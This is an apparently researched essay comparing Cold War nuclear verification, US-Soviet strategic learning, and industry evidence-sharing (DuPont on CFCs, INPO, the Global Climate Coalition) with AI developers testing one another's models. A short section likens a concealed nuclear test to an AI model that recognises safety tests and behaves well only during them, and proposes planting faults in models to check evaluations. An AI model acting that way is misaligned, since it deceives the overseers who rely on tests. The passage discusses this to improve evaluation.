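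President Reagan preferred to measure yield with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lowered an electrical cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and engineers estimated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. The administration expected this to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet test sites. But if engineers misjudged the cable's distance from the bomb by one metre, the estimate for a test near the limit could be wrong by about 50 kilotons.

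In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one explosion on its test site. In August, the American on-site equipment, CORRTEX, gave about 155 to 163 kilotons for an American explosion in Nevada, which was over the 150-kiloton limit. TASS reported that distant Soviet seismographs, the method that the Americans called unreliable, gave 140 kilotons. An American official insisted that the yield was "clearly below" the limit. The readings were compatible, since a CORRTEX result of 155 with an error factor of 1.3 allows for a yield of about 119 to 202 kilotons. But the Americans now had to argue, as Soviet officials had had reason to, that a reading over the limit does not prove a violation.

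The Soviet explosion followed in September. Priestley and Walter, who had worked on the 1986 project, recorded it with colleagues at four stations within 750 kilometres and estimated its yield at 118 kilotons in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion* (1990). They used Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, above the hot rock that weakens P-waves in Nevada. A station in Norway had also recorded these waves from four earlier Soviet explosions. When a Soviet journal published the yields of those explosions in 1989, the four yields estimated from the Norwegian recordings were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published ones, the accuracy the Americans claimed for CORRTEX. The US government refused to release the official yield of the September explosion, although the Soviets had reportedly agreed, so outsiders could not check the 118-kiloton estimate against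 it.

### What remained in dispute in 1990

In February 1990 the US government stopped alleging "likely" violations and wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September, with detailed new rules for measuring yields. Burns had defended the charge of likely violations less than three months before the first joint measurement, so that experiment may have helped to end the charge. Its effect is hard to separate from those of a new president, the exchange of yields in June 1988 and the end of the Cold War. Scientists had also understood the main error since 1977, and the government had chosen to correct only part of it.

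Joint measurement narrowed the dispute about yield because both sides were estimating one physical quantity, could compare two methods on the same explosion, and had to submit their own tests to the same instruments. A total ban involved different questions. In 1982, Sykes and Evernden argued in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that seismic networks could monitor one even if a country took extreme measures to hide small explosions. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, from the Livermore laboratory, called a verifiable total ban "a contradiction in terms" because no technology could give absolute assurance about very small tests. Both papers could be right about the instruments, and more recordings could not settle their disagreement about how much assurance was enough.

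Some American officials opposed a total ban no matter how well it could be monitored. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations promoted CORRTEX partly to delay one, since the method works only when engineers know in advance where an explosion will happen. The best evidence is a written admission in 1988 by Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post at the Defense Department, that officials hoping to slow down a ban regarded the method's limitations "as virtues".

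The Soviets may also have had other motives for cooperating. A foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that, after the pause in testing failed to win over the Americans, Soviet negotiators mainly wanted to avoid offending them because they hoped for agreements on other weapons. Their acceptance of CORRTEX is therefore weak evidence that they had come to trust American intentions.

### Seismographs and AI tests

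The Nevada formula went wrong in much the same way as Anthropic's 2025 audit, whose set-up suited Claude but caused problems for OpenAI's models. A method that works well on one side's own tests or models can exaggerate a rival's faults, and the rival will notice the error first.

A nuclear test muffled to hide it from seismometers resembles an AI model that recognises safety tests and behaves well during them. Raising either possibility can sound like an accusation. Press's argument for muffling experiments also supports planting faults in AI models to see whether tests find them.

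A bomb's yield was easier to agree on than most of what AI developers test for. Chemists can work it out from radioactive debris, which gives seismologists a correct answer to check their estimates against. Among AI tests, only those of hacking ability come close to having such an answer. The treaty also limited what the instruments measured, whereas an AI test measures only part of what makes a catastrophe likely.

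Developers could still copy the exchange of known yields by giving each other some models with planted faults and revealing the faults after the tests. Each would then learn how often its own methods went wrong on a rival's models.

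## Whether the United States and the Soviet Union came to think alike about nuclear war

The seismologists in the test-ban talks could check their estimates against real explosions. Nobody could do that for a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, so beliefs about what might start one, and how much of the world would survive it, depended on theory. Several political scientists argue that the two countries came to share much of this theory because American experts taught it to Soviet experts, who taught it to their leaders. If they are right, this teaching led to a lasting change in how Soviet leaders understood the danger, and AI companies would need a similar change in their rivals' decision-makers.

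### How an idea might reach a rival's leaders

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, calls these experts an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. Leaders turn to such people when they face a problem they don't understand, and two governments are more likely to cooperate if their experts give them the same answer.

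In the nuclear case, the community was American at first. In the late 1950s, a group of physicists, economists and strategists began to argue that some weapons were dangerous whoever owned them, because they gave an advantage to whichever side struck first. Enemies could therefore both gain by limiting them together. According to Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the group helped officials prepare their bargaining positions, proposed ways to verify treaties and passed its ideas to the Soviet Union.

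Joseph Nye's distinction between simple and complex learning helps in judging whether the Soviets learned anything. Simple learning means finding better means to the same end, as when a government discovers that the enemy can shoot down its missiles and adds decoys. Complex learning changes the ends, as when a government concludes that being able to disarm its enemy makes war more likely, and stops seeking that ability. *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987) looked at five topics, including the weapons' destructive power and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, and found different degrees of learning in each.

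Matthew Evangelista explains how scientists could affect policy in a dictatorship. Very few people made Soviet decisions, so outsiders had few ways to influence them, but an idea that reached the top could quickly become policy. Evangelista (1995) found in *The paradox of state strength* that supporters of disarmament had considerable success with Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. When the political system opened up after 1989, they could argue more freely but achieved less.

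Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that research on epistemic communities has mostly consisted of single case studies of scientists. Researchers are unlikely to write a case study of a conference that changed nothing, so the published cases, including these, probably make experts look more influential than they usually are.

### Why a defence can provoke a larger attack

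The case scholars cite most is missile defence. An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, destroys an incoming nuclear missile before it lands. In the 1960s, American critics argued that ABMs would make both countries less safe.

One reason was the arms race. Suppose a country thinks that 100 of its warheads must be able to reach their targets to deter an attack. If its enemy builds a defence that stops half of them, the country needs 200. But it can't test the defence, and its spies say the defence might stop anything from 20% to 80%. A cautious planner assumes 80% and builds 500. If the defence stops only 20%, 400 warheads get through, four times as many as if the enemy had built no defence. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, making a similar point about how the United States would overreact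 to Soviet defences.

The other reason was the risk of panic in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 300. Whoever strikes first destroys 700 of the enemy's warheads on the ground and stops the remaining 300, so it escapes unharmed. Without defences, those 300 would land and striking first would be suicidal. Two governments that have defences might each decide that waiting is too dangerous, even if both want peace.

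Not everyone accepted the first argument. A strategist writing around 1980, in an essay reprinted in *From the Archive* (2021), rejected the idea that each side's weapons were a simple reaction to the other's, and blamed it on scholars who didn't know how American weapons had come about. The history of the 1970s gives this critic some support. The United States and the Soviet Union all but banned missile defences in 1972, yet the number of American strategic warheads more than doubled during the decade and the Soviet stockpile kept growing fast. Defences could still have made the race worse, but they were clearly not its main cause.

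### From Pugwash to Glassboro

In 1957 scientists from both blocs met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the conferences that followed took its name. The Soviet government hoped to use them for propaganda and tried to control what its delegates said. Rani (2022) tests Evangelista's claims about the meetings in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* and points out that Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear strategy with Americans.

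In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American case against ABMs. Later that year, after several informal meetings, he had become more sympathetic. The evidence comes mainly from two Americans who met him before and after, and they may have been inclined to remember their arguments as persuasive, but Rani finds it strong enough to conclude that the meetings changed some scientists' minds. The Americans could return to the argument repeatedly, and the Soviets had come to trust that they sincerely thought limits on ABMs would serve Soviet interests too, whereas articles in American journals argued from American interests.

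The argument also travelled through official channels. Over lunch on 16 January 1964, William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, suggested to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that both countries give up large missile defences. Nazarkin (2021) quotes the account in Dobrynin's memoir. Soviet leaders could therefore have heard the proposal without Pugwash.

In February 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told the British prime minister and foreign secretary in London that he "fully understood the view" that one side's defences would stimulate the other to build more offensive weapons, according to notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). He said he didn't want to develop anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) because they were very costly. But he thought that if the United States and the Soviet Union both gave up defences, they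 would spend the savings on offensive missiles, and that if every country could perfect a defence, nuclear war would become impossible. He was appalled by the American point that offensive weapons were cheaper, and asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way".

He went further in public on the same visit, telling reporters that defensive systems could not be considered a cause of arms races. Six days later *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that he had declared the Soviet government ready to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons, evidently because someone in Moscow wanted a different answer on the record.

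President Johnson tried again in June, when he met Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin replied that he didn't quite agree, and complained that the Americans were taking a commercial approach. Johnson explained that afternoon that he wanted to discuss offensive weapons too. Two days later Kosygin said again that the proposals seemed to cover only defences, and Johnson corrected him. Kosygin also doubted that they could achieve much while the Vietnam War continued.

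The setting didn't help. Dobrynin later told the American ambassador to Moscow that Johnson should have let McNamara talk to Kosygin alone, because the large audience had inhibited him. Dobrynin had found McNamara much more convincing in private. The lunch also ended before McNamara had finished.

Kosygin had reasons to refuse however well the case was presented. The United States had roughly twice as many long-range missiles in 1967, so a freeze would have preserved its lead. American policy was also inconsistent. In a speech that September, McNamara explained why defences would feed the arms race and also announced that the United States would build a limited defence against China.

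Kosygin accepted the Americans' account of how defences affect an enemy's behaviour but rejected the policy they drew from it. Similarly, two AI executives might agree that withholding a model would slow a race, while one of them suspects that the proposal is a way to keep a competitor behind.

### What changed in Moscow

The two governments announced on 1 July 1968 that they would hold talks, which began in November 1969. In April 1970 the Americans proposed allowing each side only one or two ABM bases, and the Soviets accepted the principle immediately. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two, and they later reduced the limit to one.

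The Soviet leadership's position changed after Glassboro. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, describes the change as radical and credits it to scientists, through the Pugwash meetings and a smaller American–Soviet study group led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. The scientists had opportunities to influence the leadership. Several knew the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, or senior figures around him. When a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about ABMs at a conference in 1967, the leadership noticed. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of Doty's group.

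But Rani found very little evidence that scientists put the case to leaders directly, and rates the evidence that scientists influenced Soviet policy as weak. Soviet officials began using the American argument in public and in talks, but they may have done so to show they were ready to negotiate.

Cost had worried the Soviet leadership for years. At Glassboro, Kosygin complained to Johnson about agencies that wanted more money than he could give them. The *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), which American officials gave to NATO allies, suggested another reason the Soviets might be sensitive to warnings about a new arms race. Their exaggerated claims about missiles around 1960 had provoked an American build-up that left them worse off, so they had learned from painful experience how one side's weapons affect the other's.

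Soviet ABM projects had also disappointed their makers. If leaders believed no defence would work, they gave up almost nothing by signing. If they still hoped for a working system, something else must have persuaded them to limit it, and the scientists' argument is the best candidate. Rani thinks the two possibilities are about equally likely. The Soviets had also caught up in land-based missiles by 1970, so a treaty no longer meant accepting inferiority.

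The two countries' actions after signing the ABM Treaty fit a limited change of mind. The Americans closed their one ABM base in 1976, soon after it opened, while the Soviets kept theirs around Moscow and modernised it. In the 1980s the Soviets also built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, as their foreign minister admitted in 1989. *The Defense and Space Talks*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favoured missile defence, argued that the Soviets had never accepted American ideas of deterrence.

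The best evidence about private beliefs comes from interviews with former Soviet defence officials in the Soviet Union's final days, which a Pentagon contractor used in a 1995 study. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) reports that Soviet leaders took part in a military exercise in 1972, the year of the treaty, and were told that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industry. A general present recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button, and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. The interviews suggest that the leaders regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe while their armed forces prepared to fight one. The officials may have wanted to seem reasonable in retrospect, but a story about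 a frightened leader would be an odd one to invent for that purpose.

On this evidence, both leaderships feared nuclear war, and there is no sign that the Soviets got their fear from Americans. American influence is more plausible on the narrower question of whether defences made war more likely. But a Soviet leader could have signed the treaty just because ABMs were expensive and didn't work, which in Nye's terms would be simple rather than complex learning.

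### Supporters who wanted opposite things

The Americans didn't agree with one another either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that officials backed the ABM treaty for opposing reasons. Gerard Smith, who ran the arms control agency, and William Rogers, the secretary of state, thought ABMs were inherently dangerous and wanted to stop them. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard thought American technology would eventually produce a much better system than the Soviets could build, and they wanted to deploy the Safeguard system at 12 sites.

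Congress led the two groups to the same position. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first phase of Safeguard, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get their 12 sites soon, so they supported strict treaty limits, which would hold the Soviets to the few sites that Congress would fund. Smith and Rogers already wanted strict limits.

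Maurer's strongest evidence is that Laird and Packard sought more defences when they saw a better chance of getting them. In the summer of 1970 Congress seemed willing to pay for more sites, and they regretted the offer that the Soviets had already accepted. In 1971 the Defense Department pressed for four American bases to one Soviet base. It later proposed thousands of small interceptors next to American missile silos, with the Soviets still limited to Moscow. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger refused because the Soviets would never agree. If Laird and Packard had come to see defences as dangerous, they would not have kept asking for more of them.

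The final text gave Smith's side strict limits at once. Laird's side kept the right to do research and some testing, and got a clause that let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. In the 1980s campaigners for disarmament also came to support the treaty, as a first step towards abolishing nuclear weapons. The United States used the withdrawal clause in 2002.

A treaty that rests on such a bargain can still be useful, and this one lasted thirty years, but it is poor evidence that anyone's beliefs converged. Brendan Green and Austin Long have argued that many American policymakers never accepted a balance in which each side could destroy the other, and kept seeking an advantage. If so, American and Soviet officials were more alike in what they did privately than in the theory they jointly endorsed.

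### Team B and the same intelligence

In 1976 the CIA ran something close to an experiment on how people interpret shared evidence. Critics thought its yearly estimates of Soviet forces understated the threat, so its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders see the same secret intelligence and write their own estimates. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet aims, usually called Team B.

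Team B concluded that the Soviets were seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the CIA of counting weapons while neglecting Soviet military writings and history, and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Pipes argued publicly in a 1977 article, *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War*, that Soviet doctrine treated nuclear weapons as a means of victory. He added that a country that had lost some 20 million people in the Second World War and emerged as a superpower might see survival differently.

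Pipes had a point about the military. Soviet commanders in the 1960s planned to strike first if they thought an American attack was coming, and American analysts had underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build. The interviews with former Soviet officials also support the claim that Soviet forces prepared to fight a nuclear war, but they contradict the inference that Soviet leaders therefore thought they could survive one. According to the History News Network's *1995 Contractor Study Finds that U.S. Analysts Exaggerated Soviet Aggressiveness*, American analysts also understated how much Moscow feared an American first strike. That fear could explain many of the preparations that Team B found threatening.

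Several of Team B's specific claims held up poorly. It thought the Soviets might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. It also found no sign that they had a new way of detecting American submarines without sound, but still suggested that they might already have secretly deployed one. As with a clean safety test, finding nothing should have lowered the estimated chance that such a system existed, unless spies were more likely to find nothing if it existed than if it didn't, which nobody had shown.

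The organisers deliberately chose members who already took a darker view than the CIA, so the exercise can't show how a neutral group would have read the files, but it is a fair picture of what happens when a company hands its safety data to a rival with firm opinions. Pipes's panel and the CIA disagreed mainly about how much could be inferred about intentions from missile counts, rather than about what the intelligence contained, so more counts could not settle the dispute. The later interviews could, because they dealt directly with what Soviet leaders had been thinking, but they took place only in the Soviet Union's final days.

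### Nuclear winter

In the 1980s American and Soviet scientists worked together to model how a nuclear war would affect the climate. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks had pointed out that such a war would start enormous fires. Soot from burning cities would absorb sunlight, heating the air high up and leaving the ground dark and cold. The heated soot would rise above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air, and could stay there for a long time.

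In a December 1983 paper, five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, estimated that a nuclear war with explosions equal to 5 billion tons of TNT (5,000 megatons) would lower temperatures in the interior of northern continents to between −15 and −25 °C within weeks. They calculated that even 100 megatons dropped on cities might have a similar effect. But their model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or oceans.

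The same year in Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran a three-dimensional model and also found severe cooling. Another Soviet pair, Golitsyn and Ginsburg, compared the smoke with natural cases in a 1984 study that Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* cites. Researchers already knew that dust storms on Mars warm the planet's air and cool its surface.

The two modelling studies were far from independent, although their agreement looked impressive and scientists in Washington and Moscow discussed it by satellite link. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov had adapted an American climate model and started from Western estimates of the smoke, so any overestimate would have inflated both results. Several AI developers relying on one biology test have the same problem.

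The international review that followed was a better check. A committee of the world's scientific unions organised about 300 scientists from more than 30 countries, including the Soviet Union, and published its findings in 1985 and 1986. It concluded that failed harvests could kill more people than the explosions, many of them in countries outside the war. That conclusion didn't depend on the most extreme temperatures, since a few degrees of cooling can ruin a rice crop.

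Better models soon lowered the estimates. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, at an American climate research centre, used a model that included winds and the heat stored in the oceans, and found summer cooling of very roughly 10 to 15 °C over northern land. Some scientists began to speak of a "nuclear autumn", though Thompson and Schneider still thought the damage to farming could be disastrous. The original five accepted milder cooling in 1990. In 2007, however, Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that the cold after a large war could last more than a decade. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would reach the upper air, because they cannot run a full-scale test.

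The scientists shared methods, criticised one another's models and converged in their views as the models improved, as Haas would expect, but policy conclusions did not converge. Sagan argued that the superpowers should cut their arsenals until no war could set off a nuclear winter. In March 1985 the US Defense Department accepted that nuclear war might severely damage the climate, but concluded that this strengthened the case for deterrence and for President Reagan's new missile defence programme. American intelligence officials suspected that Moscow was using the subject mainly for propaganda.

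Both leaders mentioned nuclear winter. Reagan said in a February 1985 interview that a nuclear war might have no winner because it could wipe out the earth as people knew it. In 2000 Mikhail Gorbachev recalled that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. His recollection deserves only modest weight, because he was explaining decisions that had made him famous, some fifteen years after the fact. Gorbachev had other reasons to want fewer weapons, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983. The climate studies may have made both men surer of what they already wanted to do.

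### Trust, access, new leaders and a scare

The effect of personal trust was most visible among scientists. The head of the Soviet delegation changed his mind after repeated private meetings, and Dobrynin found McNamara convincing when they were alone. Neither man received secret data, but each heard an argument from someone he had reason to think sincere and had time to raise objections. Rani found no sign that this trust spread to officials who hadn't attended the meetings.

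Whether a change of mind affected policy then depended on access to leaders. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov headed the committee that published the Golitsyn and Ginsburg study and advised Gorbachev. But people could use access to promote any opinion, and Pipes, of Team B, joined Reagan's White House staff in 1981. Soviet scientists were also not the only people with access to their leaders. Podvig (2013) shows from Soviet documents that the Soviet response to Reagan's missile defence programme emerged from dealings between the armed forces, the defence industry and the political leadership, which never held a single view of it.

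A new leader can quickly make changes that years of persuasion have not achieved. Scientists had been arguing against missile defences and nuclear tests since before Gorbachev took power in 1985, and he was readier to act on their arguments than his predecessors were. Different people were now in charge, though from outside it looks as if the country changed its mind. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) add that scholars have built dozens of models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy but neglected the failing economy, which would have pushed any new leader towards cheaper policies. An AI company's position could also shift suddenly if its board replaced the chief executive, without anyone having learned anything from a rival.

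The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual example of a shock from which both sides drew the same lesson. Within a year the two governments had set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Weil (2011), in *Back from the Brink*, weighs theories of learning against competing explanations based on the balance of nuclear forces, the Soviet quarrel with China and domestic politics. The Soviets also drew a second lesson from the crisis. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet diplomat, told an American negotiator soon afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to them again, and over the next eight years the Soviet Union built more land-based missiles than the Americans had.

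## Chemical makers and reactor operators who shared evidence of harm

Competing companies have also pooled evidence about the harm their products might do. Three such cases, from the chemical, nuclear and fossil fuel industries, ended very differently. Unlike Cold War governments, which could not leave their rivalry, a company can drop a dangerous product, sell a safer one, or end up in court over what it knew.

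### The makers of chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1972 it invited the other producers to discuss what happened to CFCs in the environment, and they set up a joint panel to pay for independent research. DuPont spent about $1 million a year on atmospheric science over the following decade, according to Smith's *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (1998).

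In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine turns ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation, into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

DuPont asked lawmakers to wait two or three years for better science. In 1975 newspaper advertisements, its chairman promised that the company would stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, notes that a trade magazine quoted the chairman a few weeks later calling the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale". The pledge gave no figure for how much ozone loss would count, and it left DuPont to judge which evidence was reputable.

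For the next ten years DuPont had little scientific reason to act. Around 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1983 it had cut the forecast to between 2% and 4%. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process had caused it.

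*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to reassess the evidence in June 1986, while that argument continued. Production figures that the companies had been pooling through their trade association showed that growth in other uses had more than made up for the decline in spray-can use in the United States. Steed and McFarland put this growth into models like those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended capping production, senior managers agreed, and in September DuPont announced its support for international limits.

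Steed also tried to persuade rival producers. European companies suspected that DuPont wanted limits because it had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and they accepted limits only if their own output could keep growing. They could read the same published science as DuPont, but they had more to lose because they still sold CFCs for spray cans, while the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

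In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFC production by about the end of the century. The following February three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. DuPont replied that severe cutbacks would be "unwarranted, counterproductive and irresponsible".

In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that NASA had assembled, reported that the northern hemisphere had already lost 1.7% to 3% of its ozone, and up to 6% in winter. Five years earlier, a forecast of similar losses over the long term had reassured DuPont. McFarland was the only industry member of the panel. He and Steed recommended ending production almost entirely, and senior managers agreed in less than a week. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, called the report "important new information"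 but gave no timetable.

### Evidence or profit

DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. Scholars who study networks of experts also give much of the credit to the atmospheric scientists, who kept governments and producers informed.

Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to profit. CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, because falling spray-can sales had left American producers with too much capacity. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. On this view, DuPont made its real choice in 1986, and the 1988 announcement only sped it up. Smith likewise argues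 that DuPont put its shareholders first throughout.

DuPont's spending on substitutes, which Smith records, is more informative than its advertisements:

| Period | DuPont's public position | Spending on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | Evidence too weak to justify wide regulation | $3–4 million a year |
| Early 1980s | Opposed further controls | None |
| After the ozone hole, 1985–86 | Limits on emissions would be prudent | $5 million |
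| From 1988 | Complete phase-out | More than $500 million by 1993 |

In the 1970s DuPont funded a search for alternatives to CFCs while its chairman mocked the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer. The search may have been an inexpensive precaution against a ban, but DuPont would have had less reason to fund it if the company had been certain the theory was wrong.

The timing is the strongest point in favour of DuPont's account. By about 1980 CFCs were earning little and its chemists had identified possible replacements, yet it ended the research on them. Profit alone doesn't explain why it changed course in 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole, or why it reversed itself within weeks in 1988, when its commercial position had hardly changed. But the new evidence also made stricter laws more likely, as DuPont's managers knew. The company would have done much the same thing whether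 it feared for the ozone layer or expected a ban. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that science, politics and economic incentives were all necessary.

DuPont's later statements closely matched its new interests. Once it had committed to substitutes, it stressed the danger of delay, and in 1991 its executives encouraged the US government to bring the CFC deadline forward. But it resisted early limits on HCFCs, replacement chemicals that also deplete ozone, though much less. DuPont was still making some CFCs in 1995 at the US government's request, although it had cut its output for sale by 75% since 1986.

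### The reactor operators

American nuclear power companies began sharing evidence after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Very little radiation escaped, but the public's reaction kept the industry from expanding for more than three decades. A presidential commission found that obeying the regulations had not been enough. It urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. By the end of 1979 the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

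The title of Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* sums up the position of reactor operators. An operator with a perfect record can still lose its business because of another operator's mistake. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Germany returned to an early phase-out of its own undamaged reactors, and a year later only two reactors in Japan were running.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026) contains the most detailed recent account of how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works. INPO wrote that part itself, so it is not a neutral assessment of INPO's success. INPO's 22 members send in operating data every month and report equipment failures and mishaps. INPO looks for patterns and sends warnings to all members, without naming the plant where a problem arose. Members keep power market data to themselves.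 They agree not to use what they learn for competitive advantage and to avoid using INPO's documents in lawsuits. These agreements make candour less risky.

A team visits each plant about every two years. For the largest reviews, 18 to 25 experts, some of them from other power companies, watch the operators handle simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, engineering, training and management. The plant receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5, and the team reports to the company's chief executive. INPO expected its members to lend it about 650 people for short assignments of this kind in 2025. These visitors also take what they learn back to their own companies.

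INPO has no legal power over its members and relies on embarrassment and money. Around 2010, its president gathered the chief executives in a private room once a year and revealed every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. The industry's insurer charged lower premiums for plants with good grades. In the late 1980s, after INPO reported workers sleeping on the job at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and harshly criticised its owner, several top executives lost their jobs.

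American reactors now run far more reliably than they did in the 1980s, with fewer emergency shutdowns and lower radiation doses for workers. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, companies earn more when their reactors keep running, and no group of operators stayed outside INPO to serve as a comparison. Emergency shutdowns also rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

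Shared inspection works poorly when a member conceals what it knows. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick was holding back the cooling water. *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* (Blandford and May, 2012) calls the incident a failure by the operator, the regulator and INPO alike. There had been signs of corrosion, but the company probably put production first, and prosecutors later charged two employees and a contractor with hiding evidence.

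Blandford and May also found that, after accidents, nuclear operators worldwide more often adopted lessons that made plants run efficiently, such as better procedures, than lessons that required immediate spending to prevent an uncertain disaster, such as flood defences. AI developers might likewise be more willing to share jailbreak fixes, which improve their products, than to adopt precautions against a loss of control that may never happen.

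Before 1979 many operators assumed that a plant that met the regulations was safe. INPO changed that belief, and operators now pay for inspections against much stricter standards. But the grades measure how well a company runs its plant. Two chief executives could accept the same grade even if one thought a meltdown in any given year was ten times more likely than the other did, and INPO would work just as well. Competitors can therefore cooperate closely on safety without agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, provided they agree on what good practice is and fear the same accident. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement resembles INPO's system of warnings, but it does not provide for rivals' staff to inspect and grade one another.

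INPO's secrecy has left the public less informed. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the regulator decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.

### The Global Climate Coalition

Oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on greenhouse gases. They too pooled scientific expertise through a committee that advised the coalition. In 1995 Lenny Bernstein, a scientist at the oil company Mobil who co-chaired the committee, drafted an introduction to climate science for members. The draft described the basis of the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions on the climate as "well established" and said this "cannot be denied", according to a New York Times report quoted by Grist (2009).

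Bernstein also reviewed the theories of scientists who doubted human influence on the climate and found them unconvincing. Climate Investigations Center's *The Voice of Industry* uses documents that emerged in lawsuits to show that the committee removed that section before approving the text. The month Bernstein rejected these theories, the coalition's public bulletin cited some of the same scientists and asserted that "no credible scientific evidence" linked human activity to changes in the climate. According to a witness before the Senate Budget Committee, a 1995 communications plan listed continued scientific uncertainty as a key message. The following year, the coalition alleged that a United Nations climate report's authors had deleted doubts from it. *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) examines that dispute.

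Private belief and public statement differed, but less than some accounts suggest. The advisers accepted that emissions could change the climate, but they approved text that called it unsubstantiated that people had already caused a significant change. That was a separate question, and a more open one in 1995. According to a later correction to Burton's account, a revised version of the coalition's public briefing did acknowledge the scientific consensus. A draft by one Mobil scientist also doesn't show what the heads of the member companies thought. Even so, the coalition's public denials went well beyond anything its own experts had concluded.

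### Reading a company's statements

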